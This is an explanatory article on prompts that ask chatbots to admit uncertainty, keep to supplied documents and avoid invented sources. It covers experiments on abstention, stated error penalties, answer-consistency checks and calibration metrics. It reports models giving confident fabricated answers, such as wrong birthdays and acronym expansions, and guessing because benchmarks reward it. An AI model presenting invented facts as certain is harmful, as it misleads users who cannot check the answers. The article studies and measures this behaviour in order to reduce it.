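# Instructions that ask a chatbot to admit uncertainty and keep to a supplied document

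## What the instructions say and what they are meant to prevent

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. It generates its answers with a large language model, which is software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such models sometimes produce false or unsupported statements that read as fluently as the rest of their output. People who build or use chatbots therefore often instruct the model to say when it does not know something, mark what it is unsure of, use only an attached document, and not invent sources. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to language models, publish recommended wordings for these instructions.

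### Where an answer can come from

The model usually receives several pieces of text before it responds. The system prompt is text placed before the conversation, usually by the developer, that tells the model how to behave. The user prompt is what the person then types. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt to supply up-to-date information and encourage habits such as discussing topics factually. The November 2026 example in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) opens with product information, including the name of the model the user has selected.

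The supplied document is text that comes with the prompt for the model to work from. A user may attach it, or a search step may fetch it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Provide supporting text*, a page in Amazon's guide to its Nova models, recommends it for basing answers on trusted material.

The model also has its memory, or parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. It can still draw on this memory when given a document, and the reader can't tell which source a sentence came from because both kinds look the same. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may answer from its own knowledge where that conflicts with the text in the prompt. Its example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional.

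In an invented example, a user attaches a short report of a trial in which 48 night-shift nurses at one hospital used either a bright or a dim lamp for six weeks. Those with the bright lamp slept 31 minutes longer on average. The report contains nothing on side effects or funding, but the user asks for a summary that covers both.

### Fabricated, unsupported, or faithful and wrong

What can go wrong here is usually called "hallucination", but people use the word in different senses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses it only for confident answers that are not true. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, the company's guidance for developers, applies it to text that is "factually incorrect or inconsistent with the given context". A true sentence that contradicts the document is therefore a hallucination under Anthropic's definition but not under OpenAI's.

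A fabrication is a specific statement, figure or reference that the model made up. "Three nurses in the bright-lamp group reported headaches" would be one. "The lamp's manufacturer paid for the trial" would be another, even if it turned out to be true, because the model had nothing to base it on. Made-up answers often change from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring this instability, describes how a model without the relevant knowledge can give incompatible answers to the same question. OpenAI reports that a widely used chatbot, asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai, gave three different dates, all wrong.

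An unsupported statement is one that the supplied document does not back, whether or not it is true. "Night work disturbs sleep" is true but unsupported if the lamp report never mentions it. "Bright light helps shift workers sleep" is harder to spot, because the report does discuss bright light, shift work and sleep. But the report covers only 48 nurses at one hospital, so a statement about all shift workers is an overgeneralisation, a claim in a summary that is broader than the claim in the text.

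A summary can also match its source and still be wrong. Suppose the true difference was 13 minutes, but somebody mistyped it as 31 in the report. Telling the model to keep to the document will not catch this error, and will more likely lead the model to repeat it. Checking the summary against the report will not reveal the error either, so the report's own accuracy also needs checking.

### The four requests

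Some instructions tell the model to abstain, which means declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge or evidence. Anthropic advises developers to give Claude explicit permission to do this. Its sample prompt, about a report on a company takeover, includes the wording "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this." Anthropic writes that this permission "can drastically reduce false information", but gives no figures. An older Anthropic page, *Claude is hallucinating*, called this giving the model a "way out" and recommended it especially for factual rather than analytical questions.

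For the lamp report, the summary would state that the report gives no information on side effects or funding, which is different from stating that there were no side effects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly says that missing evidence should not automatically become a factual "no". The request can also make a model too cautious. Declining to give the 31-minute figure because the report is short would be over-abstention, which means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly.

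**Label what is uncertain.** A confidence label is a word, tag or number that shows how certain the model is of a statement. It lets the model give an answer with a warning instead of abstaining. The lamp summary could say: "With only 48 nurses, the true difference may be well above or below 31 minutes (inference, not stated in the report)." The tag follows OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, whose sample rules tell the model to label a statement "as an inference" when it goes beyond what the sources directly support.

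That tag shows where a statement came from, and a model can be quite sure of an inference. A label such as "90% sure" states the model's confidence, and its reliability depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If calibration is good, about nine in ten statements with that label are true. OpenAI's advice has also changed with its models. The prompts in *Using GPT-6.2* focus on finishing long tasks. When a detail is unclear, they instruct the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, which it must still state, and to continue instead of stopping.

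**Use only the document.** Amazon Web Services recommends adding "DO NOT USE INFORMATION THAT IS NOT IN REFERENCE TEXTS!" to the prompt. Anthropic tells developers to restrict Claude to the provided documents "and not its general knowledge". For long documents, it also suggests having the model copy out relevant quotations before it starts the task. In the lamp report example, the instruction means that the summary should leave out anything the model has learned elsewhere about bright lamps and headaches, even if it is accurate.

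It is less clear whether an instruction to use "only the document" permits reasoning from it. Some of the 48 nurses in the report used the dim lamp, so fewer than 48 used the bright one, even if the report does not state this. Google Cloud's guide gives conflicting advice. According to one passage, a blanket "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic logic or arithmetic, and the guide recommends wording that expressly allows deductions from the text. Further down, a sample prompt for a "strictly grounded assistant" forbids the model to assume or infer anything from the facts provided. A developer who copies the sample may well run into the problem described in the earlier passage.

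An instruction to flag doubtful sources asks the model not to invent sources and to say when a real one is weak. For the first part, OpenAI's guide uses the wording "Never fabricate citations, URLs, IDs, or quote spans." The guide also tells the model to say when sources conflict and to attribute each side. A prompt can also list signs of a weak source, such as unnamed authorities, marketing language, or a forecast presented as an event. In the lamp summary, the model would then point out that the finding rests on one small trial at one hospital, and that the report does not name the funder.

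The request partly conflicts with the document-only instruction. A model can detect from the lamp report alone that the funder is missing. But it would have to use its memory, which the instruction rules out, to recognise that a journal has a poor reputation or that a later trial failed to find the effect. Users who paste both lines into a prompt rarely say which takes priority.

### "Do not hallucinate"

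The best-known instruction of this kind is also one of the bluntest: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information." In August 2024 a Reddit user searching the files of a test version of macOS 15.1 found it in what looked like the prompts behind Apple's new AI features. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, reproduced the prompt, which helps users reply to email and also asks for a reply of no more than 50 words. The instruction caused some argument in AI forums, and heise online's *AI*, a news report on the find, mentions experts who doubted that a model could reliably follow it.

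Apple's wording names the error to avoid but not what the model should write instead. Anthropic's sample prompt gives the model a sentence to use, and OpenAI advises developers to define how the model should behave when evidence is missing. Specifying the alternative seems more promising, because a model completing an email has to write something in place of the missing information.

Anthropic has not claimed that its own wordings fully prevent hallucinations. In October 2025 its guidance ended with a reminder that the techniques "don't eliminate [hallucinations] entirely" and advised readers to validate critical information, especially for high-stakes decisions. The November 2026 text no longer has that reminder. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users, *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, still warned in its June 2026 version that Claude can display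 quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact, and told users not to rely on it as their only source of truth.

### Why a model fills the gap

An instruction to admit ignorance would be unnecessary if models did so by default. On 11 November 2025 researchers asked three chatbots, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, what the letters PGGB stand for. Each gave a different wrong answer, among them "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none said that it did not know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) opens with this episode and attributes such answers partly to how models first learn and partly to how developers test them.

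A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This works well for anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling, so models seldom misspell. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't infer it if the date is missing from the training text. But the model has still learned that a date belongs after "was born on", so it produces a plausible one.

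Kalai and colleagues turn this into a proof by way of an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random, and sort it. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The theorem then ties writing to sorting:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

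Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones. The term δ measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of the training text. Both corrections tend to be small for birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date and next-word training lowers δ. So where nothing in the training text helps to sort true from false, the model must often write falsehoods, even if the training text contained no errors.

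A further theorem shows that, in a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination after this first stage is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method of using the items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. A birthday that appears only in a single obituary suggests that many others don't appear at all. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text.

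This account explains invented references less well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors publicise their work, so a book or article title usually appears in many places, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model can therefore garble the details of even a well-known publication.

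Developers train their models further after this stage, partly to remove such errors. The second half of the explanation is about why the errors survive. Most popular tests of language models mark each answer right or wrong and give an abstention the same zero as a mistake. Suppose that a test asks for a birthday the model does not know, and a right answer earns one point:

guess: (1/365 × 1) + (364/365 × 0) ≈ 0.003 points; "I don't know": 0 points

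The guess is almost certainly wrong, but on average it still scores better than admitting uncertainty. Models are "always in exam mode", as the paper puts it, because developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. The tiny advantage adds up over thousands of questions, so it can affect those choices.

The effect shows up in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate, but two other measures give a better picture. Coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, was 99% for o4-mini and 48% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The false-answer rate, the share of those answers that are wrong, was about 76% for o4-mini and 54% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.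 A user who cannot check the answers would be better off with the newer model, although it was still wrong more often than right when it answered.

The explanation's claim about next-word prediction has stronger evidence behind it than its claim about tests. The first is a mathematical result for an idealised setting, and Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments that largely support it. The second is an argument from incentives. They surveyed popular tests and found that the vast majority grade in this way, but their experiment, which states the penalty for errors in the prompt, uses finished models rather than models trained under different scoring.

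These habits do harm in tasks like the lamp summary. Reports of medical trials commonly include a sentence on side effects and another on funding, so a model has had many chances to learn how such sentences are worded. The user has asked for both, but the report covers neither, and "No serious side effects were reported" would fit smoothly into the summary. Permission to write "the report does not say" makes that honest sentence an acceptable way to finish the task, though the model still has to detect that the information is missing.

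## Permission to say "I don't know" and stated penalties for error

The most basic of these instructions is for questions that have an answer the model may not know. For example, someone might ask what year the bridge in a small town opened. With no supplied document or search tool, the model has only its memory, a set-up researchers call "closed-book". The date is probably in some local newspaper, but the model may never have learned it.

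A model abstains when it responds "I don't know". A safety refusal can sound similar, but the model may know the date and decline because an answer might do harm, for example if the question looks like part of a plan to damage the bridge. A hedge such as "probably 1931" still gives the user a date, so it isn't an abstention. Someone in a hurry will write down 1931 and forget the "probably", so it makes sense to mark a hedged answer right or wrong like any other.

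A chatbot can give a wrong answer even when asked to answer only "if you know." When researchers at OpenAI used that wording to ask an open-source model for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave a wrong date on each of three attempts. Measuring how often such a clause fails requires thousands of questions and a way to score non-answers.

### How to mark silence

SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which o4-mini guessed so often, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe the ideal as getting as many questions right as possible while not attempting those on which the model is not confident. This is usually called selective answering. Coverage and the false-answer rate can both be calculated from the three grades.

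Neither number measures whether the model declined the right questions. Suppose a model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all, but it says "I don't know" to about half of them at random. It now gives about 250 wrong answers instead of 500, but it also gives about 250 fewer right answers. The false-answer rate stays at about 50%, so it correctly shows no improvement. But that rate would fall to zero if the model answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 999.

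To judge an abstention, one has to know what the model would have answered. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, find out by asking twice. In the first stage the model may answer or say "I don't know". Whenever it abstains, a second stage demands its best guess. No user would ever see that guess. Its only purpose is to sort the abstentions into those that stopped an error and those that wasted a right answer. Two rates come out of this:

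error capture rate (ECR) = wrong answers withheld / all wrong answers, forced guesses included

correct-answer retention (CAR) = right answers given / all right answers, forced guesses included

Adding them gives a single measure of how well the model aims its abstentions:

J = ECR + CAR − 1

A model that withholds every wrong answer and gives every right one has J = 1. A model that tosses a coin to decide whether to answer withholds half its wrong answers and gives half its right ones, so its J is 0. A model that always answers also gets 0 (ECR 0, CAR 1), as does one that never answers (ECR 1, CAR 0). J is negative if the model withholds a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Medical researchers use the same formula, called Youden's J, to rate diagnostic tests. Here a wrong answer corresponds to the disease, and abstaining corresponds to a positive test result.

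J has a limitation too, because it gives equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of right answers kept. Someone looking up a drug dose would gladly lose many right answers to avoid one wrong one.

### What a plain permission does

Zong and colleagues ran their main comparison on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions built from the public database Wikidata, many of them about obscure people and things. They used three fairly small models: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each model received the questions first with no instruction, then with an instruction to respond "I don't know" when uncertain.

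With the instruction, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 0.97 to 0.290 and its false-answer rate from 0.533 to 0.220. This is easier to picture with 1,000 questions:

without the instruction: 970 answers, of which 517 wrong and 453 right

with the instruction: 290 answers, of which 64 wrong and 226 right

The instruction therefore removed about 453 wrong answers and about 227 right ones, or one right answer for every two wrong ones. In the second stage, when GPT-5 mini was forced to answer the 710 questions it had abstained on, it guessed about 257 correctly, so more than a third of its abstentions were over-abstention. J was 0.35, well above chance but far from precise.

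Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points. The instruction then loses 227 points and saves 453 × L, so it improves the total score when L is above about 0.5. Few people would set the penalty for a confident falsehood lower than that, except perhaps in a quiz or a brainstorming session. A user who only wants a lead to check elsewhere might still be annoyed to get an answer to fewer than three questions in ten.

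The same instruction had an extreme effect on Llama 3 8B, cutting its coverage from 0.963 to 0.002, or roughly 30 of the 14,267 questions. Its false-answer rate was low, at 0.121, but with so few answers that figure is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. J was 0.006, and the model was about as useful as a program that always responds "I don't know".

The effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was mild. Its coverage fell from 0.999 to 0.704, and its false-answer rate fell from 0.444 to 0.325. Per 1,000 questions, it gave about 215 fewer wrong answers and 80 fewer right ones. That is a better ratio than GPT-5 mini's, although Gemini still gave far more wrong answers.

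The same sentence made one model cautious, made another stop answering and changed a third only slightly. A developer who moves a prompt to another model can't assume that the permission will have the same effect, and can only find out by testing it on questions with known answers. Part of the problem is that "when uncertain" sets no threshold. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a date is uncertain, and so is one that assigns 5%, but most users would want only the first answer.

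### Putting a price on errors

A prompt can set the threshold by stating what an error costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × L on average. This beats the zero for abstaining when

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold t, and the model should answer if its chance of being right is higher than t. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in most of the tests that developers use, the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that no single penalty suits every use. A made-up capacity limit for an elevator, for example, does more damage than a made-up expansion of an acronym.

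Instructions can also state the same stakes as a reward. If a right answer earns full credit, "I don't know" earns 75% and an error earns nothing, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. For anyone who works out the average scores, this is the same rule as a penalty of 3 for an error.

I-CALM, the method that gives the paper by Zong and colleagues its name, combines stated stakes with two other additions to the prompt. The model has to give a number for its confidence in each answer. The prompt also lists five principles, among them "Do not make assumptions without evidence" and "Be responsible for your words and their consequences". In the main version the stakes are +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. Answering then pays when

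p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 > 0.4, or 2p > 1.4, or p > 0.7

The model's developer does not retrain it and no points ever change hands. The payoffs are only words in the prompt.

The table converts the published rates for GPT-5 mini into counts per 1,000 PopQA questions. The last three rows each show the results with one part of the I-CALM prompt removed.

| Prompt or method | Answers | Right | Wrong | J |
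|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 970 | 453 | 517 | 0.04 |
| "I don't know" instruction | 290 | 226 | 64 | 0.35 |
| Confidence ranking | 564 | 382 | 182 | 0.48 |
| I-CALM | 564 | 364 | 200 | 0.44 |
| I-CALM without payoffs | 760 | 433 | 327 | 0.33 |
| I-CALM without confidence | 250 | 185 | 65 | 0.30 |
| I-CALM without principles | 680 | 394 | 286 | 0.38 |

Compared with the bare question, I-CALM removed 317 wrong answers and lost 89 right ones, or about 3.6 errors removed for each right answer lost. The ratio for plain permission to say "I don't know" was two. But I-CALM also let through three times as many errors as plain permission did, because it allowed nearly twice as many answers. Someone who needs very few errors and doesn't mind unanswered questions could reasonably prefer plain permission.

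Confidence ranking did slightly better still on this model. The researchers collected an answer and a confidence number for every question, sorted the answers by that number, and kept them from the top down until there were as many as I-CALM had given. This yielded 18 more right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones per 1,000. For GPT-5 mini, then, the instructions about payoffs and principles selected good answers no better than a simple cut-off on the model's own confidence number. The cut-off does require a program that reads the number and hides the answer if it is too low, which a person typing into a chat window would have to do by eye.

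With the other two models, I-CALM had a higher J than confidence ranking, at 0.38 to 0.33 for Gemini and 0.49 to 0.28 for Llama. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% across the three models. Most of that comes from a 78% gain with Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three. The gain with Gemini was 16%, and GPT-5 mini showed a loss of about 8%.

The bottom rows of the table show what each part of the prompt contributes. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered more questions and got more wrong. Without the request for a confidence number, it abstained even more often than under the plain permission and was slightly worse at choosing when to abstain. Writing down a number such as "0.8" before deciding seems to stop the model from abstaining over every small doubt. Removing the five lines of principles added 86 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so the principles mostly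 prevent wrong answers. For Gemini and Llama, adding the principles brought the largest improvement of any single step. Zong and colleagues also tested the principles one at a time and found that none accounted for the whole effect.

### A bigger threat changes little

If the model worked out the average payoffs, changing them would drastically change its behavior. Zong and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 mini a prompt that stated payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, then raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. With the higher penalty, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% confident, so it should have declined nearly all of the obscure questions in PopQA. Its false-answer rate barely changed, from 0.418 to 0.425.

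Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a much larger effect, reducing the false-answer rate to 0.285. When abstaining is worth 40 points and a right answer is worth 1, the best strategy is never to answer, but the published rates imply that GPT-5 mini still answered around four questions in ten. Multiplying all three point values by the same factor made almost no difference. This is how a model maximizing its score would behave, but so would a model that largely ignored the numbers.

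This suggests that telling a model "a wrong answer would be a catastrophe" works less well than telling it "saying you don't know is a good answer here". However, the finding comes from one small model, and the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested seem to have been less sensitive to framing. In a small side experiment, those models performed about the same whether the prompt described the stakes as a penalty or as a credit. The wording of the prompts may explain some of the difference. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the conclusion explicitly, for example by adding that the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right, so that it doesn't have to work out a threshold from the payoffs.

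The stated scoring rules can also be used to check whether the answers were worth giving. Under I-CALM's rules, a model should answer only when it has at least a 70% chance of being right, so fewer than 30% of the answers should have been wrong if the model had judged its chances well. The actual error rates were 35.5% for GPT-5 mini, 32.2% for Gemini and 51.5% for Llama. GPT-5 mini averaged 0.645 − 0.355 = 0.29 points per question it answered, less than the 0.4 it would have earned for "I don't know", and all three models would have scored higher by never answering.

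That poor result doesn't mean a silent model would be more useful. Llama, which rarely answered under the plain permission, would score close to the maximum that silence can earn, but nobody would use it. The score shows that the models answered too readily for the stated stakes, while J shows that they could still distinguish their shaky answers from their reliable ones fairly well. GPT-5 mini's forced guesses under I-CALM were mostly wrong, and the model gave many of them a confidence of only about 0.3. Its confidence in the right answers it gave without being forced clustered between 0.8 and 1.

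The prompt improved the models' choice of which questions to answer fairly consistently. Zong and colleagues built it up in steps, adding first the payoffs for right and wrong answers, then the reward for abstaining, then the principles. J rose at each step in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. On PopQA, the false-answer rate fell further for obscure subjects, where a user is least likely to notice a mistake, than for popular ones. The overall error rate, counting forced guesses, changed only slightly, because the prompt helps a model choose which answers to give but adds no knowledge. All of the questions had one short answer, so these results don't show what happens in a long response with many separate claims.

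### Leading models under stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues tested a similar idea on larger models in February 2026. They call it an "open rubric" because the question comes with its marking scheme. The four models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, although the code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. Each model received all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no marking scheme and then with one that gave a credit of 0, 50%, 75% or 90% for abstaining. These credits correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer.

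Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right when given only the question. It got 46% right when it was also told that only right answers earned credit, that errors carried no penalty, and that it should therefore guess, so without that instruction it had been withholding right answers to nearly one question in ten.

The effect was larger in a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. Given only the questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have gotten wrong. The older o4-mini hardly changed, getting 20.6% right without the marking scheme and 20.2% with it, because it had already been guessing. GPT-5-mini therefore got fewer questions right than o4-mini when the marking wasn't mentioned, but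 more when both were told that guessing carried no penalty.

At a penalty of 1, the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Stating the penalty took a sentence or two of text and raised this score for all four large models. It rose from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 7 to 14 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4.

With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but they still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, even though the prompt had made it worthwhile to answer only when more than 75% sure. At a penalty of 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

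This result, from different questions and much stronger models, agrees with the I-CALM result. Stating a penalty moves behaviour in the right direction, but the number in the prompt does not guarantee that level of accuracy. Someone who writes "answer only if you are at least 90% sure" should not expect nine in ten of the answers to be right.

The test questions may make this look worse than it would be in ordinary use. SimpleQA and PopQA ask about many obscure facts, and a model that is overconfident about the vice-presidential terms of a nineteenth-century Mexican general may do better on everyday questions. Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so how a model behaves when given only the question matters at least as much as how it behaves when given a marking scheme.

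### Asking twice

The same experiment included a remedy that does not require the model to judge its own chances of being right. The researchers had each model answer the question twice, independently, then showed it both answers and asked whether they were consistent. If they were, the user would get the first answer, and if not, "I don't know". The check can catch made-up answers because they tend to change from one attempt to the next, while a date the model has learned usually stays the same.

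The published scores for the bare question allow one to work out how the answers split, to within about a percentage point:

| Model | One answer: right / wrong / none | With the check: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

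The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models. Gemini lost 10 points of right answers and 19 points of wrong ones. For Claude, the check removed only a third of the errors. Claude was already abstaining on a third of the questions, so it had perhaps withheld its least certain answers before the check began. The remaining errors would then be ones it repeats fairly consistently, and the check cannot catch a mistake that the model makes the same way twice.

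At a penalty of 1, the check alone scored higher than the stated penalty alone for Gemini (52 against 46) and GPT-5 (28 against 18), and the two were about equal for Grok and Claude. Using both was best for all four, with scores of 55, 30, 26 and 17. At higher penalties, the check can turn a negative score into a positive one. Out of 100 bare questions, Gemini's single answers would score 71 − 3 × 28 = −13 at a penalty of 3, and its checked answers would score 61 − 3 × 9 = 34. At a penalty of 9, even the checked answers would score about −20.

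Kalai and colleagues ran this comparison mainly to make a point about incentives. The check lowers every model's plain accuracy because it always loses some right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt included the marking scheme, the check improved scores at every penalty. It helped a little even with no penalty, because the researchers then had the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

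An ordinary user can do a version of this by asking the same question in two separate conversations and comparing the answers. In a single conversation, the second answer would not be independent of the first. A developer has to call the model three times instead of once and wait longer for the result.

### Where current models stand

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has more recent closed-book figures. It asks factual questions about business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong answer subtracts one (a penalty of 1 in the terms used above), and abstaining loses nothing.

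Scores have climbed quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a net score of 20, with 57% of its answers right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 and 79% right. This comparison understates the progress, because the October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

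Subtracting a model's published net score from its published percentage of correct answers gives its percentage of wrong answers. Fable 5.2 got 79% right with a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong and the other 9% were abstentions or partial answers. GPT-5.5 had 57% right, 37% wrong and 6% abstentions or partial answers, so much of the improvement comes from more correct answers. When Fable 5.2 did not answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

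Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not right, including partial answers and abstentions. The figures imply a rate of about 57% for Fable 5.2 and 86% for GPT-5.5. This measure is easy to confuse with the false-answer rate, which divides wrong answers by all answers given and is roughly 13% for Fable 5.2. The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* mixes up the two, describing the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. It reports rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the correct definition, these rates fit what Kalai and colleagues saw on SimpleQA, where Gemini hardly ever abstained and Claude often did.

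Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates in the current ranking of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 4%. When they lack the right answer, they almost always abstain or answer only partially. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier edition. Models that small can answer few questions correctly, but they can get a very low rate by declining nearly everything, as Llama did on PopQA. The rate doesn't measure how many right answers a model withheld, and J can't be calculated from the test because it has no second stage with forced guesses.

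For a user with a lot at stake, who might set the penalty for a wrong answer at 9, Fable 5.2's leading net score would fall to about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than not answering at all. The prompt didn't state such a penalty, and the model might well abstain more if it did.

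## Confidence labels and what the model knows about its own ignorance

GPT-5 mini gave many fewer right answers when it was allowed to say "I don't know". A confidence label avoids this loss because the user still gets the answer and can decide what to do with a low-confidence one.

People ask for confidence labels in several forms. A percentage ("1931, 70% sure") is the most precise and the easiest to compare with results. "High", "medium" and "low" are quicker to read but have no definite meaning unless the prompt defines them, for example by setting "high" at nine in ten or better. Hedging words such as "probably" and "I think" fit into ordinary sentences. Some users paste in a prompt asking the model to put a tag such as [Unverified] before anything it can't confirm. The tag can't show degrees of confidence, and it is a little misleading because a model working from memory hasn't verified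 the untagged statements either.

### Calibration and ranking

Labels can be well calibrated, and they can also rank well, which means that right answers get higher numbers than wrong ones. A set of labels can have either quality without the other. Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are three ways of labelling the same ten answers:

| Labels | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
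|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | all 60% | all 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | all 95% | all 85% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | four at 80%, two at 40% | one at 80%, three at 40% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The flat labels are perfectly calibrated, since six of the ten answers marked 60% are right, but they don't show which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same example of a constant 60%. The inflated labels rank every right answer above every wrong one, so a reader who knew to discard everything below 90% would keep all six right answers and none of the wrong ones. But a reader who took "85%" at face value would believe four false statements.

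The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups with similar labels and finds the gap in each group between the average label and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

For the inflated labels this gives 6/10 × |1 − 0.95| + 4/10 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.37. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn that the result depends on how many groups one chooses. They prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups:

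Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The Brier score for an answer is (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the model's actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, a stated confidence of 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, while a stated confidence of 90% gives 0.33.

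AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the labels rank right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one has the higher label. AUROC is the share of these bets you win, with a tie counting as half a win, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The mixed labels allow 24 such pairs, with 12 wins, 10 ties and 2 losses, which gives an AUROC of (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

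Researchers disagree about whether AUROC or ECE matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) considers AUROC less useful because a model can inflate all its confidence scores equally without changing its AUROC. Yona and colleagues recommend moving away from ECE because it can hide a model's inability to tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Which measure matters more probably depends on who uses the scores. A developer with a few hundred test questions can discover that answers marked "85%" are usually wrong and set a cut-off accordingly. Somebody who sees a single answer marked "85%" can't do this, so they need about 85% of answers with that label to be correct.

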